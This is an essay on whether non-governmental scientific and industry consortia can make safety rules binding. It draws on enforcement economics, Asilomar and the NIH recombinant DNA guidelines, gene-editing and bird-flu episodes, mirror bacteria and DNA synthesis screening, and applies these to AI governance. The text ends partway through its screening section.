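# Can non-governmental scientific and industry consortia set binding safety norms for AI?

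## What makes a privately written rule binding?

People who do dangerous work, or the organisations around them, write private safety rules without a government ordering them to. Molecular biologists wrote some in the 1970s for experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Companies that make synthetic DNA wrote others about which orders to check, and stockbrokers, internet engineers and software security researchers have their own. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too, and three of the largest, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan a joint standards authority. Writing such a rule is easier than getting a firm or laboratory to follow it when that means losing a contract, a publication or a lead over a rival.

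The bodies that write these rules differ mainly in what they can do to someone who ignores the rules. A scientific community consists of the researchers in one field. They share journals, funders and conferences and can agree on a rule, but they have no management to order anyone to follow it. A trade consortium is a group of companies that agrees on common rules, usually by contract or as a condition of membership. (From here on, "consortium" alone means any non-governmental group of firms, laboratories or scientists that agrees on common rules.) A standards body writes technical rules and usually leaves adoption to others. A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its industry and punishes breaches, often under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for American brokerage firms.

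Here, a rule is *binding* if those it covers follow it even when breaking it would otherwise benefit them, because a breach brings a penalty they cannot easily avoid. This differs from legal enforceability, as the diamond trade shows. Diamonds are small, expensive and nearly untraceable, so a dealer who takes stones on credit and disappears may be beyond a court's reach before anyone files a claim. Contract law covers the sale but does little to secure payment. *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* (Richman, 2009) describes what New York's dealers relied on instead. The roughly 1,800 members of their club had to bring disputes to a panel of fellow dealers. A member who failed to pay what the panel awarded lost his membership, and the club hung his picture in the trading hall with a caption about the default. The world's twenty-two other diamond exchanges hung up similar pictures. No law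 or club rule stopped anyone from trading with him afterwards, but dealers refused because it would have damaged their own reputations.

### The arithmetic of a breach

Economists treat the decision to break a rule like any other choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that is weighing up a single breach, three quantities matter: the gain from the breach (*G*), the chance that somebody detects it and the consortium acts (*p*), and the penalty (*L*). Assume that the firm keeps the gain even if someone catches it, and that it cares only about the average result. With probability *p* it ends up with *G* − *L*, and with probability 1 − *p* it ends up with *G*. On average it gets

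*p*(*G* − *L*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *G* − *pL*

and so it complies when *pL* is greater than *G*, that is, when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the everyday version: as a first approximation, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100.

Whether a firm has reason to comply depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In a hypothetical case, a breach is worth 100 to a firm and the chance of detection is 0.5. If the consortium can only expel the firm, and membership is worth 20, the expected penalty is 10 and the firm gains 90 on average by cheating. Better monitoring would not remove the incentive to cheat, because even if detection were certain, the firm would lose only 20 to gain 100. If the firm instead lost access to a market worth 1,000, the expected penalty would be 500, five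 times the gain, and the firm would have reason to comply as long as the chance of detection stayed above one in ten.

This model is crude, since real firms misjudge the odds and some have scruples, but it explains why so many industry codes are weak. Expulsion hurts a firm only as much as membership is worth to it, which is often little. Nash, writing about the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining.

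The size and frequency of breaches also matter. If the chance of detecting one offence is *p*, Stigler notes, the chance of detecting at least one of *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.5, a firm that breaks a rule three times has an 87.5 per cent chance of being caught. Repeat offenders therefore tend to get caught, while a firm that cheats once, for a very large prize, has a much better chance of escaping detection. A flat penalty makes this worse. Stigler gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. A consortium whose only sanction is expulsion has the same problem, because a firm that has already done enough to be expelled faces no further penalty for doing something worse.

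The formula also implies that doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker reports, however, that people with judicial experience commonly believe that a change in the likelihood of conviction affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does. If this is also true of firms, inspection deserves more effort than the formula suggests, provided the penalty is large enough to matter.

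Members must also be willing to punish. Each member that shuts out a cheat loses some business, and any one of them could profit by quietly continuing to trade. In Richman's example, a dealer keeps trading with a defaulter in return for a premium. If enough dealers did so, and the premium were smaller than the defaulter's gain, default would be profitable. The diamond exchanges avoided this because a dealer who traded with a defaulter risked his own reputation. A consortium without a similar deterrent has a smaller *p* than one would expect from its monitoring budget.

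### Where the cost comes from

A penalty large enough to satisfy the inequality can come from loss of membership, a gatekeeper, a state, or loss of professional standing.

Membership can make a private rule binding when the members make up most of the market. According to *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001), the Memphis Cotton Exchange may expel a member who refuses arbitration or ignores the award, and its ninety member firms typically handled about three-quarters of the American cotton trade. Bernstein found that merchants complied promptly with awards under this private system, which had lasted since the mid-1800s.

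A gatekeeper controls something others need, such as funding, insurance or market access, and can withhold it from those who break a rule. In 2004 a committee of medical editors announced that, from 2005, its member journals would require researchers to enter a clinical trial's design in a public registry before enrolling patients. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that the largest registry held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect. The editors had no authority over anyone's research, but they controlled access to journals in which researchers badly wanted to publish. Web browsers have similar power over the companies that vouch for websites' identities. Large customers can also act as gatekeepers, and The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* concludes that private standards work best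 in oligopolies, markets dominated by a few big firms.

A state can back a rule that others wrote. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, the US National Institutes of Health made the recommendations a condition of its funding. (This case belongs under gatekeepers as well, since the agency's lever was money.)

Professional standing is the least tangible of the four. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard campaigned to keep nuclear results from Germany, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back a new experiment on carbon. Loke reports in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that some regard this decision as a turning point. Respect for colleagues started the practice, but the campaign succeeded only after the National Academy of Sciences, with the journals' support, organised a programme to filter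 and withhold sensitive papers.

There are other reasons to doubt that reputation alone can enforce a burdensome rule. The diamond dealers came mostly from family firms in close-knit, observant Jewish communities, where a man who defaulted could lose his honours in the synagogue and his children's entry to the trade. Few industries could copy that. Even there, as Richman stressed, the club could compel only those who strongly wanted to stay in the business and keep their neighbours' respect. The arrangement also did not last in that form. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) describes how trust among the merchants eroded and they lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

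### Outsiders

Even if every member obeys the rule, a few outsiders can undo most of what the members achieve. An outsider is a firm, laboratory or country that can do the dangerous work but has not joined the agreement.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eight laboratories sign an agreement to give up nine-tenths of their dangerous work, and two do not. Before the agreement, the eight together produce 8 units of risk a year and the other two produce 40 because they are more reckless. This is a plausible assumption, since whoever gains most from dangerous work has the least reason to sign. Even if every member complies fully, total risk falls only from 48 units to 40.8, or 15 per cent.

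That assumes the abandoned work simply disappears. It may not. Customers can take their orders elsewhere, and researchers can change employers. Let *M* be the members' original risk, *c* the share of their work that they give up, *s* the share of that abandoned work which outsiders pick up, and *k* the number of times riskier the work is in outsiders' hands. The change in total risk is then

*cM*(*ks* − 1)

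which is negative only if *ks* is less than 1. If all the abandoned work moves to outsiders who are exactly as careful as the members (*s* = 1, *k* = 1), total risk goes back to 48 and the agreement has achieved nothing except a change of address. If the outsiders run twice the risk on the same work, the total rises to 55.2. At that level of carelessness the agreement does net harm as soon as more than half of the work moves.

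The four sources of compliance differ in whom they can bind. The threat of expulsion has no effect on a firm that never joined. A gatekeeper can bind such a firm if the firm needs what the gatekeeper controls. The medical journals' rule, for example, applied to any researcher in any country who wanted to publish in them. A state can bind everyone inside its borders. Professional standing mainly influences people within the profession, and has little effect on a company or foreign laboratory that does not care what the profession thinks.

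### The historical record, and five tests

Few consortia have tried to restrain a dangerous technology. During a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Loke searched for cases in which private actors coordinated on problems not obviously related to profit, with minimal involvement from governments and standards bodies. Loke found 20 leads through an internet search, the literature and colleagues' suggestions, then spent an hour or two on each and scored it for similarity to AI development. Six cases were both similar enough and well enough documented to include. The two most successful were Szilard's campaign and Asilomar.

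Five conditions seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- The risk was salient, usually because of a recent event or a worrying experiment.
- The government looked likely to step in if private actors did nothing.
- The field or industry was small. Four companies held 80 per cent of the synthetic DNA market, for instance.
- Gatekeepers such as journals or large customers gave their support.
- Scientists with strong credentials stood behind the effort, though not all of them had to.

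No single condition was decisive, and the threat of government action seems to have been absent in Szilard's case. Loke acknowledges that the cases are few, that many come from biotechnology, that the ratings are subjective, and that the causes are hard to separate. In several cases a government later made the private rules official, so even the successes are poor evidence of what private actors can sustain by themselves.

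The list also mixes reasons to write a code with reasons to obey it, which the arithmetic keeps apart. A small field makes cheating easier to spot and a gatekeeper raises the penalty for it, so both directly affect whether a given firm complies. New regulation, by contrast, would fall on the whole industry, including firms that complied, so a firm that cheats bears only part of the burden it brings on. The threat of regulation therefore gives an industry a good reason to write a code, but gives each member a somewhat weaker reason to obey it. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, is more optimistic about such threats and counts them among the ways effective programmes discipline their members. It adds, though, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and without some such check nobody knows which members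 to discipline.

With six cases, counting successes will not settle much. It is more useful to put the same questions to each case:

- Who was covered by the rule?
- Who could detect a breach?
- What did a breach cost whoever committed it?
- Who stayed outside?
- Did the dangerous work stop, or did it go on in a tidier form?

A high rate of compliance does not show whether a rule prevents dangerous work. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a study of international treaties, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with the regulatory agreements they sign, but argued that this is often because states draft treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Companies that write their own safety rules can do the same.

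Even a rule backed by a real penalty can change paperwork more than practice. In *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011) checked 152 trials published by the medical journals that required registration. At registration, 38.8 per cent had nothing in the field for the primary outcome, the main result a trial is meant to measure, although most of these gave the information elsewhere in the entry. For 77.6 per cent, the target sample size in the registry did not match the published article. The editors had warned that they would treat entries with missing fields as inadequate, but they still published these trials. Registration did make it possible to compare the articles with the earlier entries. But an editor can easily see whether a paper has a registration number, while checking the entry against the manuscript takes more work, which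 the journals evidently did not do consistently.

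## Can scientists halt dangerous research by agreement?

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes so that she could study them. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that when Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz gave up the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to colleagues he dropped it too.

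That settled the matter for one laboratory. At a conference in June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms. The participants were excited and worried, and they voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, quoted in Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, they warned that "such hybrid molecules may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The academy asked Berg to chair a committee.

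The committee replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists throughout the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. It asked for caution, but not a halt, in work that put other animal genes into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science. Two of them, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had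 developed the method that the letter sought to restrict.

This moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, seems to have held. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known violation, although nobody inspected laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. Irving Johnson of the drug maker Eli Lilly recalled that his company also stopped work until after the meeting. But the moratorium was easy to obey. It covered two kinds of experiment that only a few groups were ready to try, and everyone expected a decision within months. It also did not cover patenting. Yi notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, halfway through the moratorium.

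The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg's committee invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. By then, as Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the participants were discussing how the research should proceed, no longer whether it should. They replaced the moratorium with safety conditions for most work, but kept a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous pathogens. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, the dissenters in the vote included Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, both of whom had signed the 1974 letter.

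### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, based the conditions on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Since nobody could estimate the risks well, they wanted protection to start high and change as evidence came in.

Containment took two forms. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the room, with measures that range from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers on the way out and incinerated exhaust air. Biological containment still works if someone spills a flask, because it uses organisms that can hardly survive outside the lab. The researcher puts the foreign DNA into a weakened bacterium using a *vector*, often a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, chosen because it does not pass easily to other bacteria.

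In June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on these ideas. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) acknowledged when it announced them. NIH defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for work in *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a version altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm this in animals.

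Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how to place an experiment on these scales. Suppose a researcher wants to study a bird gene. The simplest method is a shotgun experiment, which means cutting up all of the bird's DNA and putting the fragments into *E. coli* at random. Nobody knows what is on those fragments, and one might carry a hidden virus, so the researcher needs the weakened EK2 bacteria and a P3 laboratory, which has restricted access and lower air pressure than the rest of the building.

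The requirements fall as the uncertainty does. If the researcher first purifies the wanted fragment to 99 per cent and shows that it carries no harmful genes, one of the two barriers can come down a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the researcher has isolated and thoroughly tested the bacteria that carry the gene, work with them can continue at P2 and EK1. For shotgun experiments with DNA from other sources, the starting points were:

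| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Least hazardous bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes, or viruses hidden among them, seemed most likely to harm people. No EK3 bacteria existed yet, so in practice scientists could do this work only in the few P4 laboratories.

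This detail also let reviewers look up what an experiment required and compare it with what the applicant proposed, which they could not do with only a general appeal for caution.

### What made the guidelines bind

The scientists at Asilomar could not punish anyone, but NIH could withdraw its funding. It paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard, state the containment and certify that the facilities existed, and their institutions had to set up biohazard committees to inspect those facilities. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the safety judgement along with the science. NIH also said it would ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment. The National Science Foundation, the Department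 of Defense and other agencies soon applied the same rules to their own grantees.

This increased both factors in the previous section's calculation. The committees and reviewers made detection more likely, and the penalty rose from a colleague's disapproval to the loss of the money that kept a laboratory open. By 1980 the rule applied to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such work, even if another source paid for the particular experiment.

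Congress also applied pressure, by proposing legislation. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, the bills of 1977 and 1978 ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. Two got through committee, but neither reached the floor. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, wanted to keep the rules flexible. As Cook-Deegan describes his position, scientists who disliked the NIH committee could accept what Congress was proposing instead. Cook-Deegan thinks researchers followed the rules at first because they feared the hazard, and soon also because they understood that a breach could make the public lose trust in the whole field.

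The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did more than threaten. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem, called hearings. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, among them clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. In 1977, on the board's advice, the council banned P4 work and made the NIH rules, with some additions, a matter of city law. (The National Library of Medicine's history is mistaken when it says that no local controls became law.)

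Scientists in Cambridge hated this. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, complained to his university that the city forbade experiments which NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and in New York, and Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory. Porton Down was presumably at least as well equipped for dangerous organisms as Harvard, so Gilbert's move probably delayed his work more than it reduced safety.

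### Who and what the rules left out

NIH had no power over companies it did not fund. This gap was small in 1976 but soon became very large. According to Scheffler, commercial applications came to make up at least 95 per cent of the technique's use. A 1980 Senate bill would have required these companies to tell the government what they were doing, but Congress did not act on it.

Most firms said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count this continuing compliance among Asilomar's successes. Firms had reasons to comply, since they wanted to avoid legislation and a public scandal, but it is hard to know how much weight to give their compliance because nobody outside them had the job of checking it. Some looked for a way round rules that threatened to become expensive. The Californian firm Genentech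 chose its site partly because it feared that other towns would regulate. Cetus moved to a neighbouring town to escape rules it expected in Berkeley. When the new town passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them.

Some biotechnology firms around Boston settled in the town with the strictest rules. Biogen, one of the industry's first companies, considered several towns in 1980 and chose Cambridge because its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and because the political battle there was already over. By then the city had accidentally repealed its own ordinance, and Biogen helped negotiate a new one. It agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused an annual permit review that could shut down a plant after the company had spent millions on it. A rival, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but met 200 worried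 residents and a board that seemed ready to ban the work altogether, and it eventually settled in Cambridge too.

Cambridge's ordinance covered everyone in the city, whoever funded the work, and companies came to value it because it made their obligations clear. This counts against the view that scientists and firms will always do better under rules they write themselves. But the companies also had a good reason to accept the ordinance, because they wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. A town without such universities might have lost their business.

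The organisers of Asilomar also excluded military uses of the technique and social questions such as the genetic engineering of humans. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty already covered it. That treaty has no provisions for verification, as Imperiale and Casadevall note, but a funding rule would not have stopped a secret state programme either, which would not need NIH grants. Because Asilomar left out military uses, its record concerns accidents in open laboratories, where the people at risk included the researchers themselves. It offers little evidence on how scientists would restrain work that a government or a customer wanted done.

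### Breaches and their price

Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the NIH guidelines in this period, and one accusation that turned out to be a paperwork mix-up. The penalties did not closely match the seriousness of the offences.

In January 1977, laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were racing several others, including Gilbert's, to clone the insulin gene. They wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which was easier to work with than the older ones. NIH's committee had provisionally approved it, but the guidelines also required certification by the director, who had not yet given it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval by telephone and apparently took it for permission. He learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. By 2 March he had confirmed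 that he had the gene. On 19 March, after his department chair had talked to NIH's deputy director, he destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a different plasmid, which NIH certified in April. The laboratory announced its success at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt.

The public found out in September from a reporter at *Science*. The Senate held hearings, and the university and NIH conducted inquiries that ended in "no further action". Years later, in a patent suit, a federal judge relied on facts that neither inquiry had uncovered. The experiment was probably safe. Tests showed that pBR322 was less likely to spread than the plasmid Ullrich used to replace it, and NIH certified pBR322 that July. But Ullrich did not have those results when he began, and a rule that researchers may break whenever they turn out to be right constrains them little.

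Congress was debating its bills that spring, and Cook-Deegan suspects that news of the breach might have led to a stricter law. The threat of legislation gave researchers a reason to follow the rules, but it also gave anyone who knew of a breach a reason to keep quiet.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School faced worse consequences for doing less. He had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated, then concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout.

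The most serious case was that of Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In July 1980 he treated two patients with a severe inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by giving them cells he had exposed to recombinant DNA. UCLA's review committee had been considering a similar proposal for more than a year and rejected it the day after he finished in Italy. Cline had told the Israeli hospital and the patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. When rumours reached NIH, one of its ethicists telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* first reported them in October.

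Cline resigned as head of his department. NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant and put conditions on the others. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. He appealed, arguing that the university's review had been slow and that the sanction was too harsh. The federal health department's appeals board upheld the sanction, finding that it was no excuse to claim afterward that nobody had been harmed (DAB, 1982). Cook-Deegan considers the punishment fair because Cline had risked his reputation for fame and lost it.

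NIH penalized Cline even though he did the work abroad, largely with money from other sources. But it did so only after he had treated the patients. The threat of losing grants deters nearly all researchers, but it may not stop one who values being first more than the next ten years of funding. Both of the real breaches came to light through gossip and newspapers, and the institutional committees had missed them. The field was small enough for news to spread, which probably helped detection as much as the paperwork did.

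### Why the rules loosened

NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, twice in 1980 and again in 1981. The 1981 change exempted most experiments in *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. That year Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary and dropping all penalties. In February 1982, however, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory at institutions with NIH funding.

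Researchers had some good reasons to ask for this. Tests on weakened bacteria showed that they spread less than people had feared. Biologists also found that species exchange genes in nature, so the new combinations seemed less strange. Nobody fell ill from a recombinant organism. The benefits were also becoming obvious, with insulin the best known. Meanwhile, scientists lobbied hard against legislation.

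Accounts of Asilomar differ on why its restrictions were relaxed. *Scientific slop*, a critique of present-day research governance, argues that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively" because scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. Imperiale and Casadevall are more generous, arguing that the fears were greatly overstated, the rules changed in line with the evidence, and the result was many useful products. I find it hard to choose between these explanations from the dates alone, since the evidence and the competition arrived together. But the participants had said in 1975 that they would revise the standards as they learned more, and the evidence did come in, which supports the more generous view.

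That last point limits what the case can prove, though. The rules were strict when few people could do the work, and were relaxed at about the time when obeying them would have been very expensive. If the danger had been real, NIH would have had to enforce strict rules for decades despite opposition from universities, companies and several Nobel laureates. Cook-Deegan doubts this would have worked. He thinks researchers would have broken the guidelines more often if the guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible.

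Other critics say that Asilomar mainly protected scientists from outside control. In Yi's summary of their case, the participants treated risk as a technical matter that only experts could judge, and left out the ethical questions and most of the people the research might affect. A radical group called Science for the People made this complaint at the time in an open letter to the participants. Its members later surveyed laboratory technicians and students, whose worries included poor training and the lack of a clean place to eat.

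The critics are largely right about the agenda and partly right about the motive. Fredrickson used the prospect of an act of Congress to keep scientists in line, and scientists lobbied to prevent it. But their wish to stay in control also helped make the rules work, because it gave people who thought the hazard imaginary, as Thomas did, a reason to comply. The more serious charge is that experts who write their own rules tend to regulate the dangers they are already willing to discuss. Cambridge's residents asked about the sewers, and their concern proved reasonable in 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

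Britain wrote its own guidelines, which according to Singer were broadly similar to the American ones but prohibited no experiments outright. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape the rules on both continents. Because of that cooperation, a researcher who disliked one country's rules had little to gain by moving to another. The cooperation depended on the same small group of scientists advising most of the relevant governments.

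### Bird flu and edited babies

Influenza researchers tried something similar in 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. That January, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a pause in such work that was meant to last 60 days and lasted a year. But the two teams had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and journals published the results during the pause.

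The signatories had no way to punish a colleague who started again early. NIH did, because it had funded both teams. When the researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, they accepted that laboratories with American funding would have to wait for the government's conditions. At other laboratories, only a researcher's own employer, funder or government could have intervened. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding a wider class of experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. This halt did not depend on scientists' agreement, and it lasted for three years.

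The agreement on human gene editing failed outright. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. Their statement named no funder, inspector or penalty to enforce it. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

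He Jiankui's university could have stopped him, and so could the hospitals and doctors whose help he needed to create and implant the embryos. A number of foreign scientists had heard about the plan, and some told him not to go ahead, but the 2015 statement had not designated anyone to report it to. China's rules already forbade the procedure but set no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court nevertheless sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

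He Jiankui and Cline both expected the achievement to outweigh the breach, and both found a place where the people who might have objected did not know the whole story. He Jiankui's penalty was much heavier than Cline's, but it also came too late to prevent the act. When one determined person can complete an act in secret, the chance of being stopped beforehand matters more than the size of the punishment, and neither statements of principle nor grant conditions do much to raise that chance.

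### The AI principles and mirror bacteria

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, the same conference centre in California. They produced 23 principles, which thousands of people signed. One asks developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Unlike the recombinant DNA guidelines, the principles were not a condition of any agency's grants, and the companies building the largest AI systems mostly pay for their own research. The principles also included nothing like the NIH tables, which would have let an outsider judge whether a particular project complied. Grace, comparing the two fields in 2015, judged that leading practitioners had backed the concerns about recombinant DNA more strongly than AI researchers backed concerns about AI. Later proposals for rival developers to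 slow down together also lack a funder that could enforce them, and they face antitrust law as well.

In the newest attempt, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, and funders not to pay for such work. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Many of the molecules of life could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one. A mirror bacterium would use the other. The scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it.

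They also estimated that nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years. If so, the agreement is still easy to keep in 2026, much as the moratorium was in 1974, because few people have to give up anything they could otherwise do soon. In some ways it starts from a better position. The work needs many specialists and years of steady funding, so a funder who refuses can stop it before it begins, which nobody managed to do with He Jiankui's work. The stated danger is also to everyone, including whoever builds the bacterium.

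The call to halt work on mirror cells has a weak point, which is that useful chemistry also leads toward them. Researchers want mirror-image proteins as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and each improvement in making them also brings a mirror cell a little closer. The call leaves most of that work unrestricted, so someone eventually has to decide where to set the limit. Funders can set it for the researchers they pay. If a laboratory has private or military money, only its government and its suppliers, including the companies that make synthetic DNA, could enforce a limit, and a supplier can refuse an order only if it recognises what the customer is trying to build.

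## How well has DNA synthesis screening worked?

A researcher who needs a gene can paste its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a company's website. The company makes the molecule and mails it. Many suppliers sell only oligonucleotides, short strands that laboratories use in large numbers. Others sell gene-length DNA, which can be several thousand letters long and is harder to make without errors.

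A DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, shows the supplier what the customer wants to make as well as who the customer is. The supplier can also refuse the order before anyone has done anything dangerous, whereas NIH punished Martin Cline only after he had treated his patients. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared synthesis with more than 200 other points where someone might stop a biological attack and found none as promising. It counted roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union.

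Some companies recognized the risk of misuse early. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared its orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2002 a team in New York State built a working poliovirus from its published sequence, without starting from a natural virus. Many suppliers still did not check their orders, and in June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

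### Two consortia and a cheaper rule

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two industry groups. In the summer of 2006, Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to agree on common practices. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German firms set up a second group in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct. Software would compare each order with GenBank, the public database of known DNA sequences, and a human expert would judge the closest match, an expensive step at a time when DNA prices were falling.

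In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a cheaper method in which a computer would check orders against a fixed list of worrying sequences, with no expert involved. Critics objected that it would catch less than the screening many firms already used. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war", and by September the method's backers had withdrawn it. In November the two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules were very similar to the German code.

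Two market leaders gave up a cheaper standard within about two months, though no law required it. That is fairly good evidence that reputation matters to these firms. But the dispute was over a public promise that any critic could read, whereas outsiders can't see how a company handles a particular order.

### What happens to an order

The IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol has five parts: sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, order refusal and reporting, and compliance with existing regulations. The founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, promised that members would check the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order.

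Software first compares the order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public database such as GenBank. It also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce and compares that with known proteins. Most orders match nothing worrying. If one resembles a regulated pathogen or toxin, a human expert decides whether to accept it, accept it after a closer look at the customer, or reject it.

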